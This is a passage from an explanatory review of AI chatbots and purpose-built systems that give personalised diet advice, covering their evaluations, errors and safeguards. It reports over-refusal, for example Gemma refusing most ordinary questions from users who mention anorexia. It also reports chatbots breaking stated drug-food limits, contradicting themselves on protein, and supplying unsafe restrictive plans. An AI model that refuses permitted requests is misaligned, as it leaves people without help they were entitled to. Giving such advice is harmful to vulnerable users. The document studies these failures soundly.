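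Other systems collect the profile automatically. *ChatDiet* (Yang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) used about three years of one person's data from a sleep-tracking ring, a smart scale and a food-logging app. The software estimated how each nutrient affected that person's sleep and heart measurements the next day, and passed the estimates to GPT-3.5, which recommended foods. Omega-3 fats, for example, have a reputation for improving sleep but seemed to shorten this person's REM sleep. This is ambitious personalisation, but a food diary can easily mislead. If someone eats salmon mostly in restaurants on late evenings, salmon can look bad for sleep even when the late nights are the cause.

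The DietGlance system built by Jiang and colleagues gets its data from smart glasses. Motion sensors and a microphone detect eating, a camera photographs the meal, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, identifies the foods and estimates the amounts. The user can correct mistakes. Ten nutrition specialists, six of them interns, estimated the nutrients in the same meals from the pictures, and the researchers compared the system with the specialists' averages:

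| Nutrient | Average difference from the specialists |
|---|---|
| Energy | 9% |
| Protein | 12% |
| Phosphorus | 53% |
| Potassium | 75% |

At a limit of 56 grams of protein, an error of 12% is about 7 grams, which the woman could allow for. But many people with kidney disease also have to limit potassium and phosphorus, and she can't use an estimate that is off by 75% to check whether she has stayed within a potassium limit. The specialists told the researchers that these two minerals matter little in everyday tracking but a great deal in kidney disease. The specialists' own estimates came from photographs and a food database, so the system's true error could be larger or smaller.

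### Why the arithmetic belongs in code

A developer can write the energy equation in a few lines of code, test it, and get the same number every time. A language model predicts the digits of a sum the way it predicts words, so it may make a mistake or use a different formula the next day. A leading model of 2026 will probably get the woman's 1,780 right, but a week of meals involves hundreds of such sums, and many products run on smaller, cheaper models. In the haemodialysis test, even the best chatbot got the calories of its own meal plans wrong more often than not.

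PA-CoT nevertheless leaves the arithmetic to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model must calculate the body mass index, daily calories and protein target whenever the profile lacks them, and always include the results among the points that the answer must cover. An error in these calculations goes straight into the advice. The worked example in the next prompt gives a recommended range of 50 to 75 grams of protein for a woman of 62 kilograms, which is 0.8 to 1.2 grams per kilogram. A model that copied this pattern for the 70-kilogram woman with kidney disease would recommend 56 to 84 grams, making her 56-gram limit the minimum.

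A better arrangement divides the work between the model and ordinary code. The model turns the user's message into fields, such as weight 70 and unit kilograms. Code checks that the values are plausible, picks the formula and calculates the result. The model then writes an explanation using the results, and code checks every number in the finished text against them. The result is still an estimate, because the equation can easily be 10% off for an individual. Here that is about 180 kcal a day, so the answer should give the figure as "about 1,800" and suggest adjusting it if her weight changes.

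### Why the order of the rules decides the answer

Suppose the woman has kidney disease and wants two protein foods for tomorrow. According to FactCheck.org, a portion of chicken has 26 grams of protein, salmon 19, lentils 18 and milk 16. Bread, rice and vegetables will add perhaps 15 grams, which leaves 41 of her 56 grams for the two protein foods. She likes chicken best, then lentils, then salmon, then milk.

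If the software ranks by preference first, it picks chicken and lentils. That pair contains 44 grams, which brings the day to 59 and over the limit, so the software has no menu left to offer. If it applies the limit first, it rules out every pair that includes chicken, at 42 to 45 grams, and three pairs remain. Her favourite of those is lentils and salmon, which brings the day to 52 grams. Software that can also change portions does better still. Serving two ounces of chicken instead of three with the lentils would bring the day to 50 grams and let her keep the food she likes most.

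The chatbot has to drop the general protein goal even earlier. No menu can contain both at least 84 grams of protein and at most 56, so a system that treats both as rules will find none unless it drops one. A compromise of 70 grams would break both rules.

When nothing fits all its rules, *Nutri-ATLAS*, a Johns Hopkins University system that can send a robot to see what is in the kitchen, relaxes them in a fixed order. It drops its targets for protein, carbohydrate and fat first, then the match with the ingredients it had chosen, and finally the user's dislikes. It never relaxes the exclusion of allergens. This order suits a healthy person who vaguely wants more protein, but it would be wrong for the woman with kidney disease. If her 56-gram protein limit were stored as an ordinary target, it would be dropped before her dislike of fish. The developer would need to store the limit with the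 allergies. If nothing then fits, the chatbot should say so and refer her to a dietitian.

Scoring the rules against each other causes a similar problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NutriOrion*, built a system for people with several illnesses, whose diets can conflict. The usual diet for high blood pressure is rich in potassium, for example, while kidney disease may call for less of it. NutriOrion gives each health problem a priority:

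priority = w₁ × severity + w₂ × urgency + w₃ × modifiability

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, the weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each one counts, and modifiability means how far treatment can improve the problem. As an example with invented scores and equal weights, high blood pressure scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, an average of 0.60, and kidney disease scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.50. High blood pressure ranks first although the kidney disease is more severe and more urgent, so the plan would lean towards potassium-rich foods such as bananas and potatoes. A score like this is a reasonable way to decide what to discuss first with a patient, but it should not be used to decide whether a potassium limit applies.

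### Rules in a prompt and rules in a filter

NutriOrion treats one group of rules as absolute, those about foods that interact with a patient's medicines. The system consists of ten agents, each a separate call to GPT-4o mini with its own role and instructions. Four of them independently assess the patient's body measurements, test results, medicines and diet, so that a finding about diabetes doesn't influence the interpretation of the blood pressure. Others use retrieved guidelines to adapt the diet to each confirmed illness, and the last ones set priorities and write the plan. The medicines agent looks up food warnings on official US drug labels, and the system puts these into the final prompt as hard constraints.

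The plans broke them anyway. The test used the records of 330 stroke survivors from a US national health survey of 2011–2012. Among those who took one of three kinds of medicine, 12.1% of the plans that could be assessed contained a food that the patient should avoid. The breakdown by medicine looks much worse:

| Patients taking | NutriOrion | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, a blood thinner | 9 of 26 plans | 6 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
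| Potassium-sparing water pills | 7 of 12 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Statins, for cholesterol | 0 of 94 | 1 of 114 | 2 of 114 |

Nearly three-quarters of the assessed plans were for patients on statins, which rarely caused a problem, and this lowers the average. Of the 38 plans for people on warfarin or the water pills, 16 (42%) broke a rule. The number of patients is small, and the warfarin standard was strict, because doctors usually advise people on warfarin to keep their vitamin K intake steady rather than give up greens. But a plan that adds spinach without mentioning warfarin is still a risk.

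Wu and colleagues trace many of the failures to vocabulary. A drug label may warn against foods rich in vitamin K without naming spinach or kale, and the model kept recommending both because they are healthy. A prompt instruction, however firmly worded, makes a forbidden food less likely but can't rule it out. To rule it out, a developer would use a food composition table to translate "rich in vitamin K" into a list of foods, and have code remove or flag them before the model writes the plan. NutriOrion ran on a small model, and the two stronger models in the comparison date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well follow such instructions more reliably.

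A system can also break few rules because its advice is vague, since advice like "eat healthily" conflicts with no medicine. One version built on Llama 3 broke no drug rules, but only 18% of its recommendations named a specific food, compared with 98% of NutriOrion's.

*Nutri-ATLAS* filters out recipes containing the user's allergens before it ranks the rest. In a small case study, all four people with an allergy got a recipe without the allergen, and the meals for the two with diabetes were listed as low in carbohydrate. But filtering depends on accurate data. One of the two with diabetes, a man of 77, got "Stuffed Hamburger-Cabbage Buns", listed at 5 grams of carbohydrate per serving. Stuffed buns normally contain several times that, so the recipe record may well have left out the dough. The system checked for allergens by comparing names, which works for peanut butter but misses the wheat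 that soy sauce usually contains. The recipes had no figures for sodium or sugar, so the system couldn't have checked whether a meal suited a low-sodium diet.

### Ranking by taste

Once the forbidden options have gone, preference can decide. *Nutri-ATLAS* scores each food by how often the user has accepted it:

preference = times chosen / times offered

A food the chatbot has never offered starts at 0.5. The formula is simple and needs no questionnaire, but its scores swing widely when the counts are small. Lentils that the woman accepted the only time they were offered score 1.0 and outrank chicken, which she accepted nine times out of ten. A food she refused once scores 0, and the chatbot may rarely offer it again, even if she just wasn't in the mood. Starting every food with a few imaginary offers, half of them accepted, would steady the scores.

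The system reached an F1 of 77.5 out of 100 on 2,269 questions from a public benchmark, compared with 63.7 for the method published with the benchmark in 2021. The questions ask for recipes that fit a person's tastes, dislikes and nutrient limits. The result shows that the system finds suitable recipes in a large collection, but not that anyone would cook them.

Real users of DietGlance described obstacles that a taste score wouldn't capture. One ate in a university canteen with few choices and couldn't follow the suggestions. Another disliked some of the healthy foods. Two wanted amounts instead of advice such as "increase protein intake". Amounts matter for safety as well as convenience, because someone with a 56-gram limit needs to know how much she is eating. NutriOrion doesn't yet give precise portion sizes, which Wu and colleagues list as future work, so its plans could name suitable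 foods for the woman but couldn't ensure that she stays under her limit.

### Writing the answer and checking it

A chatbot can receive the right personal data and still give advice that contradicts it. ChatDiet's prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to rely only on the estimates for that person and the listed foods. In one published example, the chatbot displayed the estimates and then contradicted them by recommending almonds for their tryptophan, a component of protein that supposedly benefits sleep. Over 400 test questions, 92% of the recommendations came with an explanation that matched the data. For questions about REM sleep, 85% did.

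Garmashov and colleagues found some evidence that it helps to check safety in a separate step. When they left out an instruction to act as an expert nutritionist, the personalisation score rose slightly, from 4.44 to 4.48 out of 5, but safety fell from 4.43 to 4.21. Adding a safety reminder to the same prompt raised safety to 4.48 but lowered personalisation to 4.31. When a separate call to the model checked safety, both scores were higher, at 4.71 and 4.68. The full process takes three calls and cost about a tenth of a cent per question.

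If the model finds clearly dangerous advice during the check, such as honey for a baby, the system has the answer rewritten up to twice and blocks it if it is still dangerous. For lesser concerns, it only adds a warning at the end. The model could put a recommendation of 84 to 112 grams of protein for the woman with kidney disease in either class. If it treated this as a lesser concern, she would get the wrong target followed by advice to see her doctor, much as the patient with diabetes got both a warning and instructions for removing her splinter. Code that compares the stated target with the stored limit would catch this error every time.

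### What the tests used in place of patients

The five systems differ as much in how their developers tested them as in how they work.

| System | Language model | Tested on | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDiet, 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 100 simulated people, 400 questions | The researchers, by hand |
| DietGlance, 2025 | GPT-4V | 33 people, 16 of them for four more weeks | The users, nutrition specialists and GPT-4 |
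| NutriOrion, February 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 330 real survey records | Two dietitians and automatic checks |
| PA-CoT, August 2026 | GPT-4o mini | 200 forum questions with profiles that a model extracted | Another language model, Qwen3 |
| Nutri-ATLAS, September 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | Public benchmarks, five selected profiles and nine robot tasks | Answer keys and automatic checks |

The limits of that approach are clearest in the test of ChatDiet, which used simulated people. Yang and colleagues randomly generated each person's responses to nutrients and counted an answer as correct if its explanation agreed with those responses. The 92% therefore measures how faithfully GPT-3.5 repeated the data it was given, not whether almonds help anyone sleep.

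Records of real patients are better than simulated ones because they include awkward combinations of illnesses and medicines that a simulation may leave out. Two dietitians rated 30 of NutriOrion's plans highly for agreement with guidelines (4.69 out of 5), but they would have been comfortable signing only 64% of them. In 37% of the assessments they noted that the plan had missed an unsafe food, and they complained that the plans didn't help with preparing the meals. Nobody has followed any of these plans. The reported improvements, such as 167% more fibre, compare the planned foods with what each patient ate on a single day more than a decade ago.

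When a language model is the judge, the score depends heavily on how the researchers define the criterion. PA-CoT scored 4.71 for personalisation, against 2.34 for a plain prompt, but this measures whether the answer visibly used the profile, not whether it used it correctly. PA-CoT scored no higher than its rivals for correctness with the same judge (3.76, against 3.90 for the best of them). Its safety gain shrank when a newer model, GLM-4.7, wrote the answers, because the plain prompt already scored 4.83, against 4.96 for PA-CoT. The gap in personalisation narrowed only slightly, from 2.37 points to 2.18.

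In the DietGlance study, GPT-4 and three human specialists rated suggestions written with and without retrieval. GPT-4 rated those written with retrieval as clearly more relevant to the request (3.80 against 3.39 out of 5). The specialists found them slightly more accurate (4.78 against 4.62) but saw practically no difference in how well they suited the person's goals and profile (4.23 against 4.21). Retrieval seems to have improved the facts without making the advice more personal.

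DietGlance is also the only one of the five that gave advice to real people and observed how they used it. The 16 people who used it for four weeks were between 24 and 33 years old, and the study had no comparison group, so it provides little evidence about how the advice would work for a 60-year-old with kidney disease. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, distinguish technical performance from performance in new populations, effects on clinical measures, success in everyday use, and outcomes that matter to patients, such as disease or quality of life. The other four have evidence only of technical performance. Zhang and colleagues note that existing studies of food recommenders that enforce dietary rules mainly show that the recommendations follow the rules more closely, and hardly any show fewer harmful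 mistakes.

A trial with patients takes years, but developers could run a quicker test now by asking the same question twice with one fact in the profile changed. Adding kidney disease, for example, should lower the protein figure from 84–112 grams to 56 and leave the calories at about 1,780. Changing her favourite food should alter the menu but neither figure. PA-CoT's marking scheme comes close to this test by reserving the top score for advice that "would change for different user". But the judge saw only one user for each question, so it could not check this.

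## Errors and harm in personal diet advice

Most people who want advice about their own diet ask a general chatbot, which lacks the allergen filters and stored limits of a purpose-built system. Researchers usually test these chatbots by describing a patient, asking for advice or a meal plan, and having dietitians compare the answer with guidelines.

### From one disease to four

*Is ChatGPT an Effective Tool for Providing Dietary Advice?* (Ponzo, Goitre and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test by a University of Turin group. On 3 November 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, what people should eat if they have diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease or one of several other conditions. They worded each question in three ways, asked it three times and kept the fullest answer, which favoured the chatbot. Two dietitians then compared each piece of advice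 with international guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 55.5% for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age, to 73.3% for fatty liver disease.

Those percentages make the answers sound worse than they were. Only two pieces of advice contradicted a guideline, and one of those merely recommended snacks to people with obesity. Much of the rest, such as advice to stay hydrated, was too general to count as matching a guideline. The vagueness mattered more for kidney disease, where ChatGPT suggested limiting protein according to the stage of the disease but gave no amounts.

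The researchers then asked about a patient with type 2 diabetes, obesity and kidney disease. ChatGPT recommended lean protein to support the muscles, then advised the patient to limit protein. It did not mention potassium or phosphorus. When the researchers specified the stage of the kidney disease, it gave separate advice for each condition and left the patient to combine them.

Ponzo, Rosato and colleagues (2024) put two cases to ten chatbots on three consecutive days in June 2024 for *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots*. One was a man of 35 with obesity and no other illness. The other was a woman of 65 with obesity, diabetes and reduced muscle mass. She didn't mention kidney disease but gave a blood creatinine level of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, which points to it at her age.

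For the man, accuracy ranged from 21.1% (Microsoft's Copilot) to 67.2% (ChatGPT 3.5). For the woman, the most accurate chatbot, ChatGPT 4.0, scored 46.2%. Three of the ten chatbots told her to both increase and reduce her protein in the same answer. A fourth wrote her a plan with more protein than it had just recommended. Topics missing from an answer scored zero, so these percentages combine wrong advice with missing advice.

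### Meal plans with too little food

Teenagers need energy to grow, so a diet plan with too little food can harm them more than it would an adult. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) tested the free versions of five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1. Each chatbot wrote three-day weight-loss plans for four fictional 15-year-olds, two overweight and two with obesity. The study compared these with a dietitian's reference plan.

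On average, the chatbots' plans contained 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's, with 115 grams less carbohydrate, 20 grams less protein and 16 grams less fat. At 4 kcal per gram, the carbohydrate shortfall accounts for about two-thirds of the missing energy. Protein made up a larger share of the chatbots' plans than of the dietitian's, but only because the total was smaller. The paper's discussion mistakenly describes the 20-gram protein shortfall as an increase. Vitamins and minerals varied from chatbot to chatbot, and no chatbot came close to the dietitian's values for all of them.

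Part of the energy gap comes from the study's design. The teenagers asked to lose weight, but the dietitian cut energy only for the two with obesity. The dietitian also multiplied resting energy needs by 1.55 to allow for activity. A factor of 1.4 would have lowered the reference by at least 200 kcal but still left a gap of several hundred kcal. The chatbots wrote the weight-loss plan that an overweight 15-year-old requested, whereas the dietitian decided that this teenager shouldn't cut energy at all.

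*An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, a 2026 study of plans that chatbots wrote for average users, also found that the plans supplied too little energy. The energy total stated in a plan can be wrong too, so checking it may not reveal the shortfall. For *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* (2026), Çalık, Demiray and colleagues gave four free chatbots the data of six real women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, in March 2026 and recalculated all 216 daily menus with nutrition software. Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the energy in its menus by 531 kcal on average. For each of the six women, it wrote a plan with a stated total of at least 1,400 kcal a day that supplied less than 1,200, a level that calls for professional supervision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the smallest errors on energy.

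### Why errors grow with the number of conditions

In 2023, 51.4% of American adults reported two or more chronic conditions, according to *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (2026). Guidelines usually cover one disease at a time, and their advice can conflict. Whole grains and pulses are good for people with diabetes but contain phosphorus and potassium, which someone with kidney disease may have to limit. A low-carbohydrate diet with plenty of meat can worsen gout.

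The number of possible conflicts between guidelines grows faster than the number of conditions a patient has. Two conditions form one pair, but the woman in the Turin test had four, which form six pairs. Guidelines for high blood pressure and obesity recommend much the same diet, but others conflict. At her weight of 93 kilograms, kidney guidance of 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram gives 74 grams a day, while a common target for preserving muscle, 1.2 grams per kilogram, gives 112.

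A language model's training data contains a lot of text about each disease but much less about this combination. The model can average the two figures and recommend about 93 grams, which satisfies neither guideline. It can also drop one figure, or include both, as three chatbots did. Including both is the easiest mistake to notice because the answer contradicts itself, whereas the other two mistakes produce a single number, stated confidently.

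Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to a single model handling all of a patient's data at once and giving some constraints too little weight. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the guidelines sometimes don't give a definite answer. European guidance, for example, leaves the protein target for older people with kidney disease to the clinician's judgement, so even a model that had learned every guideline perfectly would have no rule to apply.

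Current models handle these conflicts much better, though not reliably. In October 2026, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues tested nine models on 76 invented patients, in Turkish and in English (*Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, 2026). Other language models marked the answers against a checklist for each patient, based on rules that a dietitian had reviewed. To resolve one conflict, for example, an answer had to apply the protein limit for kidney disease instead of the higher target for weight loss. The dietitian also marked a sample of the answers and agreed with the marking models on 90% of items.

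The five commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, covered 81% to 92% of the checklist but fully resolved 57% to 89% of the conflicts. The GPT and Claude models had the lowest share of answers with a critical safety problem, at 5% to 8%.

The prompts made the task easier than it would be with questions from the public. They listed every diagnosis, medicine and laboratory value, and told the model to consider them together. The woman in the Turin test gave one laboratory value and left the chatbot to work out what it meant, which is closer to what patients write. However, Göz and colleagues ran the models at a low reasoning setting, so a higher setting might give better answers.

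### The man who replaced salt with bromide

In the best-known case of harm, a 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, report that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months.

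Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Bromide poisoning was common in the early twentieth century, when many medicines contained bromide, but few doctors now see it. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so it isn't known how he worded his question or whether he mentioned eating the substitute. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors think this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted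 to know.

The chatbot may therefore have correctly answered a question about chemistry. His belief that chloride was the harmful part of salt needed correcting, and a question about his purpose could have revealed it. He had studied nutrition at college and was already on a very restrictive diet, so he might have found bromide without a chatbot.

In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put a version of the question to four chatbots in October. None repeated the mistake, though Illingworth found important omissions in their answers. The result is encouraging, but the original wording is lost, so nobody can rerun the conversation that preceded the poisoning.

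### Allergens in meal plans

The evidence on allergens comes from tests in which nobody ate the meals. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT wrote 56 diets for people with food allergies, and one nut-free plan contained almond milk, an error that a simple check of ingredient names would have caught.

Many allergens, like the wheat in soy sauce, are hidden inside compound foods. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* counted how often chatbots named such a food without properly describing its ingredients. Gemini did so in 20% of its answers, Llama in 22%, ChatGPT in 52% and Claude in 70%. One example was a Spanish flan with no ingredients listed, and a user who has never made flan may not know that it normally contains egg and milk. Errors of all kinds were about twice as common when the patient asked for a particular cuisine.

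A model can break compound foods down into ingredients as a separate step. *Improving Personalized Meal Planning with Large Language Models* tested this on 15 meal plans. Llama-3 70B achieved an F1 of 0.89 out of 1, GPT-4o 0.84 and the smaller Mixtral 0.69. These scores are good enough for estimating nutrients but too low to protect someone with an allergy, who still has to read the labels. Even if 99% of meals were safe, a week of 21 meals would have a 19% chance of including at least one unsafe meal (1 − 0.99²¹).

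### Advice that feeds an eating disorder

Chatterjee and Rascoe's *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (NPR, 6 December 2026) reported that chatbots' advice could make eating disorders worse. Stephanie Kile, a dietitian at the American treatment programme Equip, says in *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* (Science News Explores) that some of her patients have turned to chatbots for help.

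Ordinary diet advice can harm users with eating disorders. A calorie target or a list of foods to avoid may help a man with obesity but encourage a girl with anorexia to eat even less. The exact limits that someone with kidney disease needs can become an obsession for someone with an eating disorder.

In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) measured how three small open models respond to such users. They created 11,712 prompts, some harmless and some risky, by combining statements about the user with requests. The table shows how often each model refused outright.

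| Type of prompt | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as "what should I eat today?" | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Risky request, such as a plan of at most 1,000 kcal, with no sign of a disorder | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary request with a warning sign, such as "I have anorexia" | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky request with a warning sign | 70% | 83% | 97% |

Gemma's refusals depended more on whether users showed a warning sign of an eating disorder than on what they asked for. It refused 94% of ordinary questions from users who showed one, such as whether someone with anorexia can eat butter, but only 2% of requests for a very restrictive diet from users who showed none. This is a serious gap because people with eating disorders often hide them. Qwen was also much more compliant when users claimed professional authority.

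An eating disorder clinician who co-authored the paper reviewed 268 of the answers and considered only 44.7% safe. Among answers to risky requests with no warning sign, 71% were unsafe for every model. Even for harmless questions, about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama was unsafe, compared with 4% from Qwen. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading products of 2026, so the rates don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude today.

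In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) posed as ten invented children aged 10 to 15 in conversations with ChatGPT 3.5 and a version of Claude between December 2023 and January 2024. Some of the children worried about their weight, and two who were underweight wanted to lose more in secret. The chatbots discouraged drastic dieting and suggested talking to trusted adults or a health professional. But they didn't ask for more information or name a regulated service such as the National Health Service, and some of their tips, such as drinking water to avoid snacking, encouraged restrictive eating.

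A chatbot built for people with eating disorders can still be unsafe. In May 2023 the American eating disorders association NEDA shut down its chatbot, Tessa, after users found that it was giving dieting tips (Michigan Public, 2023). *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, a review, describes a randomised trial of a later chatbot, Therabot, which more than 70 specialists had spent over 100,000 hours refining. People who used it for four weeks had a greater reduction in eating disorder symptoms than people on a waiting list. The trial shows that a carefully built chatbot can be better than nothing, but it didn't compare Therabot with a therapist.

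### Safeguards and what they cost

Screening questions are the easiest safeguard to add. Asking "what do you want to use it for?" might have prevented the bromide poisoning. But each extra question drives some users away, and people who hide an eating disorder will answer dishonestly. A chatbot therefore also needs checks that don't depend on the user's answers. For example, code could add up the energy in every plan and hold back any under 1,200 kcal a day. This would catch both the 1,000 kcal request and the plans whose stated totals were too high. It would mainly inconvenience people on a supervised low-energy diet, who already have a professional to ask.

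Chatbots often refer users to professionals, perhaps because this takes almost no effort from the developer. ChatGPT repeatedly told the patient with diabetes, obesity and kidney disease to consult a dietitian in the same conversation where it gave contradictory advice on protein. A referral is more useful if it includes what to ask and how soon, such as "ask your kidney clinic this week how much protein you should eat". It still doesn't help much if the user can't get an appointment.

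A chatbot that refuses to give a meal plan avoids giving a bad one, but it may also withhold useful advice. In the ten-chatbot test, Gemini and Copilot gave neither patient a meal plan. For the woman with four conditions, this was arguably right. Gemini's general advice on protein got the highest mark of the ten, 3 out of 4, while others gave self-contradictory advice. But the refusals also left the man with obesity alone without a plan, when ChatGPT 3.5 could suggest a suitable calorie target.

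Needless refusals add up because most questions are harmless. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about food disclose an eating disorder and the other 950 ask harmless questions. At Gemma 2's rates, the chatbot would refuse about 47 of the 50 and 48 of the 950, so about half of its refusals would be of harmless questions.

Pucci and colleagues report that the clinician in their study marked every outright refusal as safe, but add that a good answer needs empathy as well as safety. Someone recovering from anorexia who asks whether butter is allowed might take a refusal to answer as a no. An answer that says butter is fine, leaves out the calories and offers a helpline would probably serve them better.

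Human review is the most thorough safeguard and the most expensive. The *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, from the European Society for Medical Oncology, recommends that tools for patients be part of supervised care. The nutritionists who edited Med-Diet's drafts in the Chinese hospital study took a median of 13 minutes per plan. At that rate, checking one plan for each of ten million people would take about 2.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,200 full-time dietitians. It makes more sense to have dietitians review only the plans for people with conflicting conditions, where Göz and colleagues suggest experts should concentrate.

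### When one serious fault should fail the answer

An answer can score well under the usual method and still be dangerous. In the test by Göz and colleagues, an average patient had a checklist of about 11 items worth about 17 points in total, with two points for each critical item and one for each of the others. An answer that got only the protein limit wrong would lose two points and score about 88%, which is within the range that the commercial models achieved.

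Ruíz Núñez (2026) proposed a different method for evaluating advice to people with cancer. These patients are often at risk of losing weight and muscle, so an articulate, friendly answer that recommends fasting could seriously harm them. The method gives separate scores for scientific and clinical appropriateness, safety, communication, transparency, and system robustness. It also defines critical safety flags, and an answer that triggers one fails regardless of its average score. For example, an answer that scored 1 out of 5 on safety and 5 on the other four qualities would average 4.2, but it would still fail if it triggered a flag.

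The framework is still a proposal, meant to guide a detailed marking scheme that researchers would then have to test. Çalık and colleagues had already done something similar in their study of polycystic ovary syndrome by counting red flags separately from the total score. On their ten-item scale, a plan with far too little energy could lose both points for that item and still score 90 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28 confirmed red flags, the most of the four chatbots.

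A veto gives a lot of power to whoever decides what counts as a serious fault. In the Indonesian study, two nutrition experts barely agreed on safety (kappa = 0.16), so an answer could pass or fail depending on who marked it. Çalık and colleagues confirmed a flag only when both of their raters had raised it independently, which reduces false alarms but misses more real faults. Suppose each rater spots 70% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

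- if both must agree, they catch 49% of dangerous plans and wrongly fail 1% of safe ones
- if one is enough, they catch 91% and wrongly fail 19%

For a safety test, it would be better to let either rater raise a flag and have a third expert check it. The list of flags also has to be short. Çalık and colleagues flagged any unjustified plan with under 130 grams of carbohydrate a day, but classed this as a reason for professional review, not as a danger in itself. Failing every such plan would reject some that a dietitian might approve.

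A chatbot that refuses almost everything, as MediPhi did in the test of false claims, can also score well under a veto. Scoring usefulness separately, as Ruíz Núñez proposes, would reveal this problem. Researchers should also include harmless questions in the test and report how many the chatbot refused.

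## Whether chatbot advice changes what people eat

A chatbot's advice improves someone's diet only if the person eats differently because of it. Expert ratings, such as those in the Stanford heart-diet test, measure only the quality of the answers. People may still stop using the chatbot, or never ask about the part of their diet that most needs to change. They may leave out a fact that would have altered the reply, skim a long reply, or agree with the advice but eat what they already have at home.

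As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the people offered a diet chatbot keep using it, 60% of those ask about their main dietary problem, 90% of them get good advice and 30% of them act on it. About 8 people in 100 would then improve their diet (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081). If every answer were good, the figure would rise only to 9. If twice as many people acted on the advice, it would rise to 16.

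### A diet coach with and without a language model

The researchers behind *When LLMs Can’t Help* ran what they describe as the first randomised trial of language models in nutrition, over seven weeks in May and June 2024. Participants recorded their meals in MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, and talked to a diet coach on the messaging service Telegram. Of the 87 people who started, 81 finished, in three groups:

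- 26 people had a rule-based coach. It read their food diary and sent prewritten messages with their own figures filled in, some with charts.
- 27 people had the same coach, but Llama 3 8B, a small open model, reworded its messages to make them more varied.
- 28 people had the reworded messages and could also ask for counselling. This came from a copy of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 2,400 descriptions of dietary struggles and 100,000 supportive replies annotated by experts.

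In the counselling, a user might write that stress made them eat more. The chatbot would restate the problem and check that it had understood, then offer comfort and a more positive way to see the situation. Finally, it would ask permission to make a suggestion, such as deep breathing.

Both features had done well in tests beforehand. Twenty crowd workers preferred the reworded messages to the originals about 65% of the time and found them more natural 72% of the time. For the counselling, the researchers measured how closely replies from six models matched the wording of approved ones. Llama 3 scored highest, at 36.5, when there were three approved replies to match. This kind of score is a poor guide to usefulness, because an older model, FLAN-T5, scored 34.8 even though its replies were often contradictory or irrelevant.

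The main outcome was how far each person's intake was from the goals MyFitnessPal had set for them. Someone with a goal of 2,000 kcal who ate either 1,600 or 2,400 would be 20% away. The table shows how many percentage points closer to its goals each group was, on average, in week seven than in week one. A negative number means the group moved further away.

| Goal | Rule-based coach | With rewording | With rewording and counselling |
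|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Carbohydrate | 2.5 | −0.9 | 6.3 |
| Protein | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Fat | 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Sodium | 1.1 | −9.1 | 7.5 |
| Sugar | 2.6 | −0.3 | −3.2 |

Counselling seems to have helped with calories, carbohydrate and sodium, but the counselling group started furthest from its goals on all three, so it had the most room to improve. By week seven it had roughly caught up with the rule-based group. It was 23.4% away from its calorie goal, compared with 21.3% for the rule-based group, and 50.3% away from its sodium goal, compared with 49.6%.

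The researchers compared each pair of groups on each of the six goals, making 18 comparisons. Only one was statistically significant, with counselling doing better than rewording alone on the carbohydrate goal (p = 0.02). Even if the language model had made no difference, about one of the 18 comparisons would be likely to reach significance at the 0.05 level by chance (18 × 0.05 = 0.9).

A weekly mood questionnaire showed no significant differences either. The group with rewording alone improved most, although the researchers had expected the group with counselling to do so.

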